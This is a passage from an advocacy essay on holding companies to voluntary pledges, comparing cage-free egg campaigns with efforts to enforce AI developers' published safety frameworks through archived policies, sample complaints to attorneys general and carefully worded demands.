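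The results are worse where companies face less pressure. Unilever reports using only cage-free eggs in Europe and North America, but its latest figure for Asia and Oceania, from 2023, is 7%. It has said it will drop its global commitment. Kraft Heinz promised cage-free eggs worldwide, but its September 2026 policy covers only North America and Europe. Elsewhere, the company will "continue to monitor" availability and price.

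The campaigners respond to a missed deadline in several stages. They publish comparisons that name each company, such as Mercy For Animals' scoring of Canadian grocers out of 200 on the strength of their policies, progress and openness. The Humane League asks companies that missed the 2025 deadline to explain why and say how they will get back on track. If a company refuses, campaigners turn to its customers. On a page headed *TELL CORPORATE EXECS*, the group invites people to write to executives at six companies that it accuses of abandoning their pledges.

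Cage-free campaigners also cite one company's success to rebut another's excuses. Hilton reports 100% cage-free eggs at its managed hotels in the Philippines and more than 95% in Malaysia and Thailand, so another hotel chain cannot easily claim that cage-free eggs are unavailable there. AI campaigners could do the same once one developer publishes signed statements about its internal testing.

Campaign pressure can win a new promise without ensuring that the company keeps it. After Marriott missed an earlier deadline, The Humane League campaigned against it and won a broader cage-free pledge. Marriott is now one of the ten companies that have not confirmed meeting their pledges in Asia. In 2025, cage-free eggs made up about 59% of egg spending at its managed hotels in Greater China, compared with 91% in the United States.

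### Preparing before anything goes wrong

Companies sometimes delete a promise they have stopped keeping. The food companies HP Hood, Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods removed their cage-free policies from public view, according to Sustainable Food Business. Anyone who wants to enforce a promise therefore needs a dated copy from before the breach.

For AI, METR's *Published company policies* keeps old versions of developers' policies, including Anthropic's from version 1.0 of September 2023 to version 3.4. Automated trackers can record smaller changes. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) compares copies of OpenAI's framework page from 9 and 10 September and gives each a time and a "hash", a code calculated from a file that changes if even one character of the file does. The tracker found no substantive change between the two copies.

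Campaigners should save their own copy of the whole page, including the sales claims around the promise, and note who saved it and how, because a judge may want a witness to confirm that the copy is genuine. Saved copies also help prosecutors, who can establish a company's public statements without its help. In Florida's suit against OpenAI, Attorney General James Uthmeier alleges the company's public statements on "personal knowledge" and everything else on "information and belief".

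It is equally useful to record who relied on a promise, preferably at the time. A hospital could write in its purchasing file that it chose a developer because outside experts test each model, and keep the salesperson's email confirming the testing. A consumer can keep the receipt and a screenshot of the promise. The Humane League quotes shoppers who say they will not buy from companies that break promises. Such comments suggest people care, but do not show that anyone bought a particular product because of a particular promise.

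Campaigners can also remove ambiguities early by asking questions when a policy first appears. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI said that its wording was ambiguous, and the Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified it before the release (Fortune (2026)). A watchdog could have written months earlier to ask whether a High cyber rating alone triggered the safeguards. An answer would have settled the company's position before it had a model to release. If OpenAI had refused to answer, the watchdog would have had a refusal worth publishing.

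### A complaint an attorney general can use

An attorney general's staff receive many complaints and know less about AI than the people who write them. A good complaint lets the staff see the possible breach in a few minutes and know what to ask for. The campaigners following the ten international companies used a table giving each company's original promise, its latest figures, what it has changed since, and the sources. The same format would suit AI well.

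The Midas Project made a similar comparison in September, Forlini reported. It checked the system cards of three later models for the risk tiers in OpenAI's framework, which anyone can do again.

For the developer in the worked example, the central part of a complaint might read:

> Section 4 of the framework in force on 1 February (copy attached) requires all Appendix A tests before more than 50 people use a new model. In a recorded talk on 20 February, an engineer said that "hundreds of us" were using the model, though we do not know whether the engineer meant model Y or an earlier version. The company said in a signed statement that it finished testing model Y on 3 March. The alleged violation is failure to comply with a published framework, and possibly a false statement about compliance. The records to request are the access list for model Y from 1 February to 3 March and the test logs.

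A demand is more credible when campaigners admit what is unknown and include the company's best defence. The request for records should be narrow, because a company can more easily resist a request for everything.

The complaint should also go to someone with the power to act. In April 2025 a coalition of nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets, which he already had the authority to do (San Francisco Foundation, *Petition for Attorney General Action*, 2025). Six months later he obtained concessions from OpenAI on its restructuring, though the petition may not have caused them.

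### When a softer promise is the better demand

The most obvious drawback of precise wording is that the company may refuse to sign. Gap rejected the Bangladesh Accord because of the legal liability it carried. Campaigners then have to decide whether a weak promise from ten developers is worth more than a firm one from two. If the danger comes mainly from the least careful company, a firm promise from the most careful one may achieve little by itself.

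A firm deadline can also be unrealistic. Faunalytics reports that food companies often set their deadlines under pressure rather than by working out what they could achieve. Campaigners can still use a missed deadline, but a company that expects to miss it may stop reporting. It may be better to ask for a later deadline and a progress figure published every six months.

Another objection is that companies will do only what the text requires. A developer could run all 14 tests in Appendix A, know that they are out of date, and still truthfully sign the statement. To address this, the demand can also require the outside evaluator to judge whether the tests were adequate for that model, and the company to publish that judgment. Because the judgment would be an opinion, it would be harder to enforce than a date, but it would expose a company that did only the minimum.

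A precisely worded demand can also keep a bad rule in place. British egg producers spent about £400 million on "enriched" cages, which are larger and have perches, and are now removing them because big buyers want no cages at all. A promise that defined good treatment as an enriched cage would have become an obstacle to removing cages within a few years. AI changes much faster than egg farming, and *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, warns that governments that respond too early risk entrenching ineffective policies. Campaigners can reduce this risk by demanding a firm procedure and putting the numbers in an appendix with a review date.

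A softer promise is sometimes the more honest demand. Nobody has a reliable test for how well a model could manipulate voters, so a fixed limit would be precise but measure the wrong thing. A developer also cannot promise that its competitors or foreign governments will agree to slow down, but it can promise to support such an agreement. A soft promise may also be the first step towards a law. California, for example, now requires safety frameworks, which developers first adopted voluntarily.

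In those cases, campaigners can let the company promise only to try to reach the goal, but ask it to commit firmly to reporting on its work. The pledge could read, "We aim to develop a reliable test for manipulation. By 1 June each year, our chief safety officer will publish a signed account of what we tried, what we spent and what failed." The company would not break this pledge by failing to develop the test, but it would if it stopped work and didn't report it.
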